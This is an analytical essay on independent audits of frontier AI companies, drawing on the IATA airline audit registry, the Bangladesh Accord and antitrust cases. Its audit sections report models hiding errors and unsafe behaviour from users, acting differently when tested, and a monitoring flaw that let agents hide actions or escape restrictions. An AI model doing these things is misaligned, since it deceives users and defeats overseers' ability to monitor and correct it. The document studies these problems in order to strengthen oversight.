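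Apollo Research's team of six will stay for four months, which is long for an outside assessment (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long testers had with earlier models before release. SecureBio spent eight days in April 2026 testing versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological risks, and Britain's AI Security Institute got an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch.

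The publication rules leave OpenAI a good deal of control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce has the final say over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

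Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined. This right is valuable because, although a company can still refuse an awkward request, the public will know that it did.

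Goodfire's assessment looks less like an audit. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to fix problems, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work. The assessment may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it probably won't show the public much about whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs, equipment and workspace, but Transluce isn't taking any other payment. This avoids the kind of fee that corrupted the audits in Gujarat, but evaluators can also depend on companies for access. A small research organization may be unable to do its work without access to frontier models, so it has some reason not to offend the companies that provide them.

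OpenAI can also drop a troublesome assessor without cancelling an agreement. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, after which OpenAI can decline to arrange another. The two organizations intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. METR's planned second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on both sides agreeing on its scope.

### Is this employee-like access?

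Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

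That rule could hide the information an auditor most needs. At Peach Bottom, INPO's inspectors missed the sleeping operators, and outside engineers working at the plant eventually reported them. An engineer at OpenAI who knew of a similar problem might not come forward if the company would learn of the conversation. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed also criticized the terms. The stated reason for the dismissals, thezvi notes, was improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right to dismiss them, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors.

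OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and they can use a procedure to get OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. The company has a reasonable case for some of the restrictions, since it needs to know who is handling its unreleased models, and a spy or a careless visitor could do real damage.

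Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if its subject has final control over much of what the investigators see. The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent company has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the article's description. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, chooses which employees Apollo may interview, and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

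Even limited access can be useful, though. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system between July 21 and August 11, 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to escape security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

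OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo and Transluce have better terms on redactions, since both can explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

### What other companies have done

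Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside an AI company. METR could read the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It also reviewed non-public evidence and wrote a private report for each company. METR needed the companies' approval to use that evidence publicly. A shared exercise like this makes companies easier to compare, but a company could still keep its worst evidence out of the published report.

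Google DeepMind has also worked with AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for its audit. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts credits for using several of the companies' models, including Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's. Credits are less of a temptation than cash, but an organization that needs them for its research would still not want to lose them.

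Free audits also won't scale far, because donors would have to pay indefinitely if every frontier developer needed several teams on site all year. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, which resembles the central pool in Gujarat. An industry consortium could collect the money, as the Frontier Model Forum already does for its other work, but its members would then pay the auditors collectively and might all prefer lenient ones, as the market makers on the NASD's committees did. Somebody other than the members would need to choose the auditors and set their fees.

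Assigning auditors at random would be difficult for now, because few organizations can do these audits. If a developer could reject two of four qualified teams on security grounds, it would still have considerable influence over who examined it. More good auditors would help, but training them will take time.

### Why a passing grade can mislead

An honest, well-paid auditor may still be unable to tell whether an AI model is safe. In Gujarat, a second engineer could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Two teams testing an AI model may get different answers because they asked it different questions, and there is no agreed test to show which team was right.

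The model also changes after the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company adjusts a model or the software around it. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine things such as governance that change slowly, return after an incident or a major release, and use automated monitoring in between.

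Even an unchanged model can become more capable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how developers and users can get more out of a trained model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, or by giving it tools and a memory. Ansari suggests that a model using such methods might match one trained with a hundred times as much computing power. An audit that found a model unable to break into a secure network may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model could do with better tools six months later.

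Published tests also become less reliable over time, because their questions can end up in the data used to train later models. A high score then partly measures memorization. Auditors can write new questions and keep them private, but a company that sees those questions during one audit could train its next model to do well on them.

Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, as Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI showed. In Gujarat, plants knew when an auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. The colleges avoided this by arriving unannounced, but AI auditors have a harder job because a model may recognize a test from its contents. Auditors can try to make tests look like ordinary work, or study records of what the model did when the company was using it. Apollo plans to examine internal use for this reason.

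Reading a model's chain of thought can help auditors if it shows what the model is trying to do. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an earlier OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. An auditor who relied on the model's own account of its work could miss important problems.

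These difficulties make bad results much more informative than good ones. An auditor who catches a model disabling its monitoring has found a problem. If the auditor doesn't see this happen, the model may be safe, but it may also have recognized the test, or it might disable its monitoring when prompted slightly differently. A consortium that gave members a seal of approval for passing audits would be relying on the weaker kind of evidence.

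Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Rahman that an employer can check an inspector by secretly changing something and seeing whether the inspector reports it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed. Four teams and one model are a small sample, but the result supports auditors' claim that they need more access than a chat window provides.

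### What company records can establish

An audit of a company's practices avoids some of these problems, because existing records don't change when someone reads them. An auditor can find out whether a developer ran the tests its own safety framework requires, how long it spent on them, and whether anyone overruled the people who wanted more time. After an incident, the auditor can trace who received the first warning and what they did with it. The auditor can also check a company's claim to have fixed a flaw.

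This kind of audit is also the most useful to an industry body, since a breach of a safety standard is often something the company did or failed to do. To punish a member for skipping a test, the body doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous. But thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. They focus on how the models behave and how well OpenAI's safeguards work, which are important questions but much harder to answer conclusively.

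Such an audit could still fail if it confirmed only that the company has a written procedure, as many audits in the chemical industry did. An AI auditor would do better to take a random sample of alerts from a company's monitoring system and find out what happened to each one. The auditor could also compare the company's list of incidents with its internal logs. For example, OpenAI told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and an outsider with access to the logs could check whether it had counted every incident.

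A company can still withhold or alter records, and there may be too many for people to read. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they delegated a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. More time and more people would have helped. Ruling out deliberate concealment requires something closer to AAL-4, or an official with the legal power to demand the original records and punish anyone who destroys them.

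### State laws on AI audits

Three American states enacted laws on AI auditing in 2026, and Illinois went furthest. According to the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI legislation and advised lawmakers on some of these bills, the state's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent third-party audit every year. It also sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. Developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, update it annually, and issue a transparency report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model. Auditors can check what the company does against its framework.

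California has started by regulating the auditors. SB 813 calls for the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will write standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", the private bodies that would check developers. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. If the state is willing to remove dishonest auditors from the registry, removal could become a strong sanction, because they would lose all their AI auditing business in California.

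Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law. A bill could follow in early 2027.

Under an annual duty like the one in Illinois, a developer can't respond to a critical report by skipping the next year's audit, as it could under OpenAI's pilots. But Gujarat's old system shows that a duty may achieve little by itself. Audits were compulsory, auditors needed certification and had to rotate, and a plant that failed to submit a report risked closure. Plants still bought false reports, because they could choose the auditor and nobody re-checked the work.

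California's working groups could learn from this by having a public body assign auditors, collecting fees in advance, and paying a second team to repeat part of each audit. But they may not have long to influence national policy if Congress passes Anthropic's draft bill and overrides the state rules. The draft bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but that wouldn't have fixed Gujarat's old system, because an auditor who charges every client the same fee still knows that a harsh report will lose next year's business.

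## Whether a private body can impose a penalty that hurts

Polluting plants in Gujarat feared an accurate audit because the regulator could cut off their utilities. An industry body has no such power, and the four views differ on whether it can impose any other penalty severe enough to change a company's behavior.

### From a warning to expulsion

The table lists the sanctions available to a private body, from mild to severe.

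| Sanction | What makes it hurt | Where it has fallen short, or could |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Executives care what their peers and directors think, or expect something worse to follow | Philadelphia Electric brushed off INPO's warnings for two years |
| Publicity | Customers, insurers, investors or officials act on the news | The chemical distributors' association would not name the companies it expelled |
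| Fine | The company can't resign to avoid paying, and the fine is large compared with what the breach saved | A member of a voluntary body can leave |
| Loss of a certificate | Buyers or business partners insist on it | A supplier whose customers never ask about ISO 14001 loses nothing |
| Expulsion | The company needs something that only members can get | The Frontier Model Forum can withhold little except information about threats |

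The order isn't fixed, since a bad headline can cost a company more than a fine. But most of these sanctions depend on people outside the body. By itself, a voluntary body can't take away more than *V*, the value of membership. If outsiders also stop doing business with the company, it loses a further amount *B*, and the penalty becomes

*S* = *V* + *B*

Suppose a breach saves an airline $5 million, membership of its trade association is worth $1 million, and contracts with partner airlines are worth $20 million. If the airline has only its membership to lose, it will cheat even if it is certain to be caught. If it would lose the contracts too, *S* is $21 million, and a 24 percent chance of being caught and punished is enough to deter it.

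### How an airline stays on the registry

The International Air Transport Association (IATA) is a trade association of more than 370 airlines, which account for about 85 percent of the world's air traffic. It runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) and keeps a registry of the airlines that have passed. IATA says the registry has over 450 airlines. Non-members can register too, but members must stay registered to keep their membership.

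Most of what follows comes from IATA's *IOSA Program Manual* (2024). IATA's auditors examine eight areas of an airline's operations, including flying, maintenance, cargo and security. They check that the airline has documented its procedures and, unlike many chemical industry audits, that its staff follow them. The audit takes at least 30 auditor-days during a week when the airline is flying, and the auditors interview ordinary staff as well as managers.

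The airline pays IATA the full cost of the audit. A similar arrangement corrupted the auditors in Gujarat, but an airline can't get on the registry by switching to a more lenient auditor. IATA chooses the team, and the airline can reject one auditor without giving a reason. IATA took over all of this work only recently. Outside organizations still carried out the standard audits under its *IPM Edition 16 Temporary Revision 1*, from early 2024. A trade association that inspects its own members has an obvious conflict of interest, but letting each airline hire an outside firm could create a worse one.

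If an airline falls short of a required standard, the auditors record a finding, and the airline has to fix the problem permanently. It has 45 days after the audit's closing meeting to agree with IATA on a plan that deals with the root cause. IATA then checks evidence that the airline has carried out the plan.

A new applicant has up to 12 months to fix everything and can't join the registry until it has. Registration lasts 24 months, but for a new applicant this period starts at the closing meeting. An airline that takes ten months to fix its problems therefore gets only 14 months on the registry, which penalizes delay without a fine.

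An airline already on the registry has to resolve its findings before its registration expires, or IATA removes it. IATA can allow up to 120 extra days in unusual circumstances. It can also accept a temporary fix for up to 180 days, usually when the permanent one depends on an outsider such as a regulator or training company.

Between audits, an airline has 30 days to tell IATA about an accident, a serious incident, financial trouble or a penalty from a regulator. IATA can then order an extra audit at the airline's expense and put a notice on the registry. It can also suspend a registration, for example when a government suspends the airline's operating certificate. Anyone who consults the registry can therefore see that an airline is in trouble, even if IATA has not removed it.

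### What removal costs an airline

Removal hurts partly because of code-sharing, in which one airline sells seats on another's flights under its own flight number. The seller has good reason to check that its partner is safe, and can either do its own audit or, with the partner's permission, read the IOSA report. IATA says sharing reports has saved over 6,400 duplicate audits. An airline that loses its registration may therefore have to host a separate inspection for each partner, and some partners may prefer to find another airline.

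Under IATA's manual, an airline that relies on a shared report takes the same responsibility as if it had done the audit itself. It must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and keep monitoring its partner. Regulators can request a report, but they must give a reason and get the audited airline's permission, unless the law obliges the airline to hand it over. The audited airline can refuse any of these requests, though a partner would probably question a refusal.

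IATA's grounds for removing an airline include missing an audit, not fixing audit findings in time and not paying bills. As with the chemical distributors' expulsions, these are mostly breaches that are easy to prove. If an airline disputes its removal, IATA can't remove it until the dispute procedure is over, which can include arbitration. An airline that fixes the findings within 120 days of the missed deadline can get its registration back.

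The rules don't require IATA to publish its reasons for removing an airline, and the audit report belongs to the airline. When an airline disappears from the registry, outsiders can't easily tell whether it refused to fix a dangerous fault, ran out of money or decided that registration wasn't worth the cost. This makes it hard to know how often IATA removes an airline for being unsafe.

### Do registered airlines have fewer accidents?

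They do, by a wide margin. The rates in the table come from IATA (2026), and the accident counts for registered airlines and members come from IATA's full-year safety report (2026). Subtracting each count from the year's total of 51 gives the numbers for the others. IATA counts an accident when someone dies or the aircraft suffers major damage, so the figures include many tail strikes and cases of damaged landing gear.

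| Airlines, 2025 | Accidents | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| On the IOSA registry | 30 | 0.98 |
| Not on the registry | 21 | 2.55 |
| IATA members | 21 | 0.72 |
| Not IATA members | 30 | 3.09 |

We can't conclude that the audit prevents 60 percent of accidents, because airlines differ in many other ways. In 2025, turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.03 for jets. Airlines based in Africa had 7.86, while those in North Asia had 0.16. If unregistered airlines fly more turboprops, or more often come from countries with poor airports and weak regulators, they would have more accidents even if the audit had no effect.

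Airlines also choose whether to apply, as chemical companies did with Responsible Care, but here the selection probably works the other way, because a badly run airline may not bother with an audit it expects to fail. An airline also has to leave the registry, at least temporarily, if its regulator suspends its operating certificate, which removes some of the most troubled airlines from the registered group.

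The gap between members and non-members also changes a lot from year to year. By IATA's figures, members had 30 accidents in 2024, or 1.11 per million flights, which implies a rate of about 2.2 for non-members, twice the members' rate. In 2025 the non-members' rate was more than four times the members' rate. The audit can't have become twice as effective in a year, so much of the change was probably chance.

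Registered airlines that don't belong to IATA give another reason for caution. IATA says that every member it is able to audit is registered. If all members are, subtracting their accidents from the total for registered airlines leaves nine accidents among registered non-members in 2025. The published rates imply that these non-members made roughly 1.4 million flights, so they had about six accidents per million, a worse rate than that of unregistered airlines. The same subtraction leaves only one accident in 2024, so the 2025 figure is weak evidence. But it suggests that the low rate for registered airlines is due in large part to the kind of airline that belongs to IATA.

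The audit may well prevent some accidents, since airlines have to fix the problems auditors find. A better test would compare the same airlines before and after they registered, or registered airlines with unregistered ones that fly similar aircraft in similar places.

Airlines can also operate without registration, and unregistered ones made about 8 million of the year's 38.7 million flights. National authorities decide who may fly, and an airline that sells its own tickets on its own routes may not need partners. IATA's penalty is therefore serious for an international airline with many code-share agreements but fairly mild for a small domestic one.

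### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. According to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed.

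The Bangladesh Accord wasn't purely an industry consortium, because the companies shared control with unions. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020) describes a steering committee of three brand representatives, three union representatives and a neutral chair appointed by the International Labour Organization. The brands therefore couldn't outvote everyone else, unlike the market makers on the NASD's committees.

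The brands mostly didn't own the factories, but they could stop buying from them. Inspectors gave each factory a list of repairs, and the brands had to require their suppliers to make the repairs and ensure that the suppliers could afford them. If a factory refused, the program terminated it, and no signatory could buy from it.

This threat is much stronger when brands act together. Suppose a factory sells 10 percent of its clothes to each of eight signatory brands. If one brand leaves, the factory loses 10 percent of its sales and may replace them within a few months. If the program terminates the factory, all eight stop buying at once, and the factory loses 80 percent of its sales and will probably have to close.

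*Binding Power* (Anner 2018), a report from a center for workers' rights at Penn State, gives detailed results for the first five years. Inspectors had identified 131,953 high-risk violations in the 1,621 factories then in the program and verified that 97,235 (74 percent) had been repaired. In 2013, 97 percent of factories had gates that could lock or collapse across an exit, and by March 2018 nearly all had fixed this. Locked exits had trapped workers at the certified factory in Karachi, so this fix alone could save many lives. Inspectors also found 50 buildings at such risk of collapse that they had to be temporarily evacuated.

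By then the program had terminated 96 factories. Termination is a real sanction, but the program used it sparingly, even though most factories had missed their deadlines. Anner counts 1,247 factories behind schedule, and 823 still had no adequate fire alarm system. Terminating all of them would have put many workers out of a job and left the brands short of suppliers.

The repairs cost money, and the same brands were paying less for clothes. After Rana Plaza, Bangladeshi suppliers' prices fell by 13 percent and their profit margins shrank. Anner argues that the program still worked because it made buyers, as well as suppliers, responsible for the cost of safe buildings.

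Factories outside the Bangladesh Accord provide a rough comparison. Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* reports that the Bangladeshi government inspected 1,549 factories and closed 513 as unsafe, so it could punish owners. But the Clean Clothes Campaign, an activist group that supports the Accord, found that 346 of 400 factories under the government's supervision had done less than a fifth of their repairs. At the time, the Accord's factories had finished 89 percent of theirs. The government's factories were probably poorer and had less demanding customers, so the comparison exaggerates what the Accord achieved. It still shows that legal power over a factory doesn't guarantee repairs.

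### Taking two brands to arbitration

A brand that tolerates unsafe suppliers gets cheaper clothes and avoids paying for repairs, so the Bangladesh Accord also needed a penalty for brands. Under Article 5, reproduced in Respect International's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2018), any signatory could take a dispute to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and if the losing company ignored the award, a court in its home country could enforce it.

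*Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013), an article on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, said the arbitration clause needed a quick review by a lawyer with experience of international arbitration. The criticism turned out to be fair. When two union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two brands in July and October 2016, the parties still had to agree on the procedural rules and where the arbitration would legally take place. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the tribunal was not in place until February 2017 and did not confirm that it could hear the claims until September. The next version of the agreement named the court and the city in advance.

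Both brands settled before the hearing on the merits, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) gives the unions' account of the second case. When the unions filed the case, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished the required repairs, and every one had at least one high-risk hazard. The brand agreed to pay $2 million toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work on pay and conditions. In July 2018, IndustriALL (2018) reported that both brands had met all the terms.

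Filing the case seems to have had some effect by itself. One of the brand's factories went from having finished about half of its repairs to more than 90 percent within a year. But many others were still near 50 percent, and the factory that improved might have sped up anyway as the program's deadline approached.

It is less clear that the settlement would deter another brand. Spread evenly, $2 million is about $13,000 per factory. Making a company pay only what it already owed also fails the deterrence condition. If the penalty *S* equals the saving *c*, then *p* × *S* is less than *c* whenever there is any chance of escaping the penalty, and a company that cares only about money will take the risk. The brand also had legal costs, but the settlement and the tribunal's orders kept its name secret, which spared it public embarrassment.

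A right to sue does little for outsiders who can't afford lawyers. The unions' lawyers worked for free, and without that help the unions might have dropped the cases or settled for less.

### The companies' own alternative

Several North American companies, including Gap and VF, set up a separate five-year program called the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, described it as legally binding too. But companies led the program, and it had no clause letting unions take a brand to arbitration.

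The Alliance did not do much worse without that clause, which suggests the clause was not essential. Its final report, summarized by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018), put its repair rate at 93 percent. It had terminated 178 factories, and 428 had completed every repair. In April 2018, the Bangladesh Accord's rate was 84 percent for the factories it then covered, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists*.

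The Alliance seems to have been quicker to drop suppliers. Devex appears to have swapped the two programs' supplier counts, about 800 and about 2,000, since Anner counted 1,621 in the Bangladesh Accord. If so, the Alliance had terminated about a fifth of its factories by spring 2018, compared with about 5 percent for the Bangladesh Accord. Dropping the slowest factories raises a program's repair rate without any more repairs, so the Alliance's higher repair rate doesn't prove that it made more buildings safe. Some of the factories it dropped may have kept supplying other buyers.

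Both programs could cut off a factory from a large group of buyers, which probably persuaded most owners to repair their buildings. The Alliance's results suggest that companies will enforce a standard on their suppliers without the threat of a union lawsuit, much as the chemical manufacturers did with distributors. The arbitration clause matters when the brand itself falls short. In the Alliance, such a brand would have answered mainly to its competitors.

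The union agreement also lasted longer. The Alliance ended in December 2018, and its brands planned to hire a local company to keep monitoring their factories. More than 190 brands signed the Bangladesh Accord's successor. In the Clean Clothes Campaign's article, a union official complained that brands that didn't sign were "getting a free ride". Inspections continue under the RMG Sustainability Council, which has published quarterly progress reports since January 2026, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Factories*.

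### Who could do this for AI?

The closest equivalent to an airline's partners would be the businesses and governments that buy AI models. Each bank that wants to use a model has to satisfy itself that the model is safe enough. If one thorough audit could replace dozens of these separate checks, customers might start to ask for it, and a developer that failed the audit would lose sales. An AI body could offer such an audit without forcing anyone to join.

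But customers would mostly ask about dangers to themselves. A bank cares whether a model leaks its data, but it may not care much that an unreleased model broke into another company's systems during a test. The clothing brands were similarly tempted to overlook dangers to other people, and they changed their minds only after more than 1,100 deaths. A customer may also want the certificate more than the safety, like the foreign companies that bought from the factory in Karachi.

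A large customer can drop a developer, as the American government did when it banned Anthropic from the Pentagon. But that was not a penalty for breaking an industry safety standard, so it is weak evidence of whether customers would use their power to make a developer safer.

Cloud providers have a stronger threat, because a developer that rents their computers can't train or run a model without them. But the largest providers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop their own models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A provider that cut off a developer would lose a big customer and perhaps damage its own investment. If the developer was a rival, the provider might also seem to be using safety as an excuse to hurt a competitor. Google runs its own data centers, so nobody could cut it off in this way.

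The providers could agree to act together, as the brands did, but a joint refusal to do business with a company can break competition law. Even if the refusal were legal, it would do little harm to a developer that had its own data centers or could rent from a provider outside the agreement.

Insurers can charge a company more after a bad inspection, as they do with American nuclear plants. If the biggest developers don't need insurance, their customers' insurers might still have some influence. For example, an insurer could charge a hospital more for using a model that no independent auditor had examined. This would work only if insurers could judge how much the risk differed between models.

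None of these parties has a formal role in the arrangements AI companies have made so far. The Forum's published membership terms, the pledges of 2023 and 2024 and the White House Accord don't require a cloud provider, customer or insurer to act against a developer that breaks its promises. The case for relying on them therefore rests mostly on analogy with other industries.

Outsiders also have no equivalent of Article 5. If the White House Accord had one, Hugging Face might have been able to take OpenAI to arbitration over a break-in, instead of asking publicly for its records. Developers would have to agree to such a clause first, and so far they have little reason to, because they can sign the existing pledges without it and xAI has sold its models from outside the Forum without obvious difficulty.

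A large customer could write a safety promise into its own contract without waiting for an industry agreement. The developer would agree to follow its published safety framework, have an outside auditor check this, and share the main findings. If the developer broke the promise, the customer could leave without paying a penalty and claim compensation. However, a customer that had built its business around the developer's model might be reluctant to leave, just as the clothing brands were reluctant to drop most of the factories that had missed their deadlines.

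## How competition law limits what members may do to one another

If the largest cloud providers agreed to stop renting computers to a reckless AI developer, the developer could sue them under American antitrust law and might win. The law protects competition, and judges are suspicious of rivals who act together, even for a good reason. A penalty strong enough to deter a consortium's members could therefore be illegal.

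Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, are illegal *per se*, meaning courts won't consider any justification for them.

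A group boycott is an agreement among companies not to deal with another company, or to pressure others not to. A company acting alone can generally choose whom it deals with.

### The dressmakers' private court

In the 1930s, the members of the Fashion Originators' Guild designed women's clothes, and other manufacturers copied the designs and sold the copies for less. The copying was legal, but the guild's members agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies. The guild sent people into shops to look for copies and set up tribunals to decide whether a dress was one. It also audited its members' books and fined those that sold to a blacklisted shop. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because the guild threatened to cut them off.

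The guild enforced its rules very effectively, but in 1941 the Supreme Court held that its boycott was illegal. The Court called the guild "an extra-governmental agency" with its own courts and punishments. It also held that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had ordered the guild to stop, didn't have to consider whether the boycott was a reasonable response to copying. Competitors who think a practice is wrong can ask Congress to ban it, but they can't enforce a ban themselves by cutting off supplies to the people who do it.

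### Excluding a company without explaining why

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that depended on private telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange. In 1959 the exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines. It gave Silver no notice or hearing and refused to tell him why.

In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange argued that it was only doing the job Congress had given it in 1934. The Supreme Court accepted that this job could sometimes justify what would otherwise be an illegal boycott. But the exchange lost because it wouldn't say what Silver had done, and so couldn't show that it was protecting investors. In 1975 the Court ruled for the exchange on its fixed commissions because the SEC actively supervised them. Government supervision can protect a self-regulator from antitrust suits, which is one more reason FINRA can do things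 that a voluntary body can't.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) concerned a buying cooperative of about 100 office supply shops that expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing. The cooperative said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership, but Pacific suspected the real reason was that its wholesale business competed with the cooperative. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, but it lost its share of the profits, which it estimated at about $10,000 for 1978.

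The Court refused to condemn the expulsion automatically. It held that courts should do so only if the group has market power or controls something a company needs to compete. Otherwise they should look at an expulsion's actual effect on competition. The lack of a hearing didn't make the expulsion illegal, because the cooperative, unlike the stock exchange, wasn't asking for an exemption from antitrust law.

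A safety body can expel a company with fairly little legal risk when membership is worth little, but the threat of expulsion then won't deter the company from breaching the standards. If a company can't compete without membership, the threat will deter almost any breach, but a court will look much harder at the expulsion.

### When a rival interprets the standard

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes a safety code for boilers that many states and cities have made law. In 1971 a small company, Hydrolevel, was selling a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water got too low. Hydrolevel had just won an important customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller.

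A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice chairman of the society's subcommittee on that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society about devices with a time delay, such as Hydrolevel's. The society's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who prepared the reply. It was sent on the society's stationery and suggested that such a device might be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

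In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, even though the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court reasoned that the volunteers had appeared to speak for the society, and that the society was in the best position to stop them from abusing its name. By the same reasoning, if an employee of one AI developer judges dishonestly whether a competitor's model has passed a safety test, the body that let him decide may have to pay damages.

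### What a safety body would need

Together, these cases suggest how to design a disciplinary system that could survive a lawsuit:

- **Objective criteria.** The body publishes them in advance, applies them to every member, and makes them precise enough that an outsider could reach the same verdict.
- **A safety reason.** Each rule addresses an identifiable danger and restricts competition no more than it has to.
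- **Notice.** The company learns what it did wrong and, unless the danger is urgent, gets time to fix it.
- **A hearing.** The company can answer the evidence and appeal. *Northwest* doesn't always require this, but a body that has heard both sides can explain its decision to a judge.
- **No control by direct rivals.** Competitors can advise on the technology, but they don't interpret the rule or vote on the penalty.

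IATA's system has several of these features, including time to fix problems and a dispute procedure. It also lets each airline decide whether to keep an unregistered partner, which is safer under competition law than a joint promise to drop unregistered partners. The Frontier Model Forum would have more trouble with the last requirement because its directors work for member companies.

A consortium can't justify every restriction on competition by citing safety. A professional society of engineers banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. A consortium can probably still require every product to pass a safety test, since companies can compete to pass it. It can't easily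 argue that competition itself is the danger, which is roughly what people who want to slow AI development believe.

Even a well-designed body would have to worry about the cost of losing a lawsuit, because a successful private plaintiff gets three times its damages. If the Forum expelled a developer that then proved a loss of $100 million, the award would be $300 million, about a hundred times the Forum's revenue in 2025. A 5 percent chance of losing would have an expected cost of $15 million, or five years' revenue. Any member found to have joined an illegal agreement could also be liable for the whole amount. The Forum's lawyers might understandably prefer to raise concerns with a member privately.

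### The European difference

European law is more open to the argument that a restriction has benefits. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it expressly exempts those that improve products or promote technical progress, as long as consumers share the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and substantial competition remains. The Court of Justice has also accepted some rules of professional bodies because they served a legitimate aim in a proportionate way. In 2002, for example, it let the Dutch bar ban lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants.

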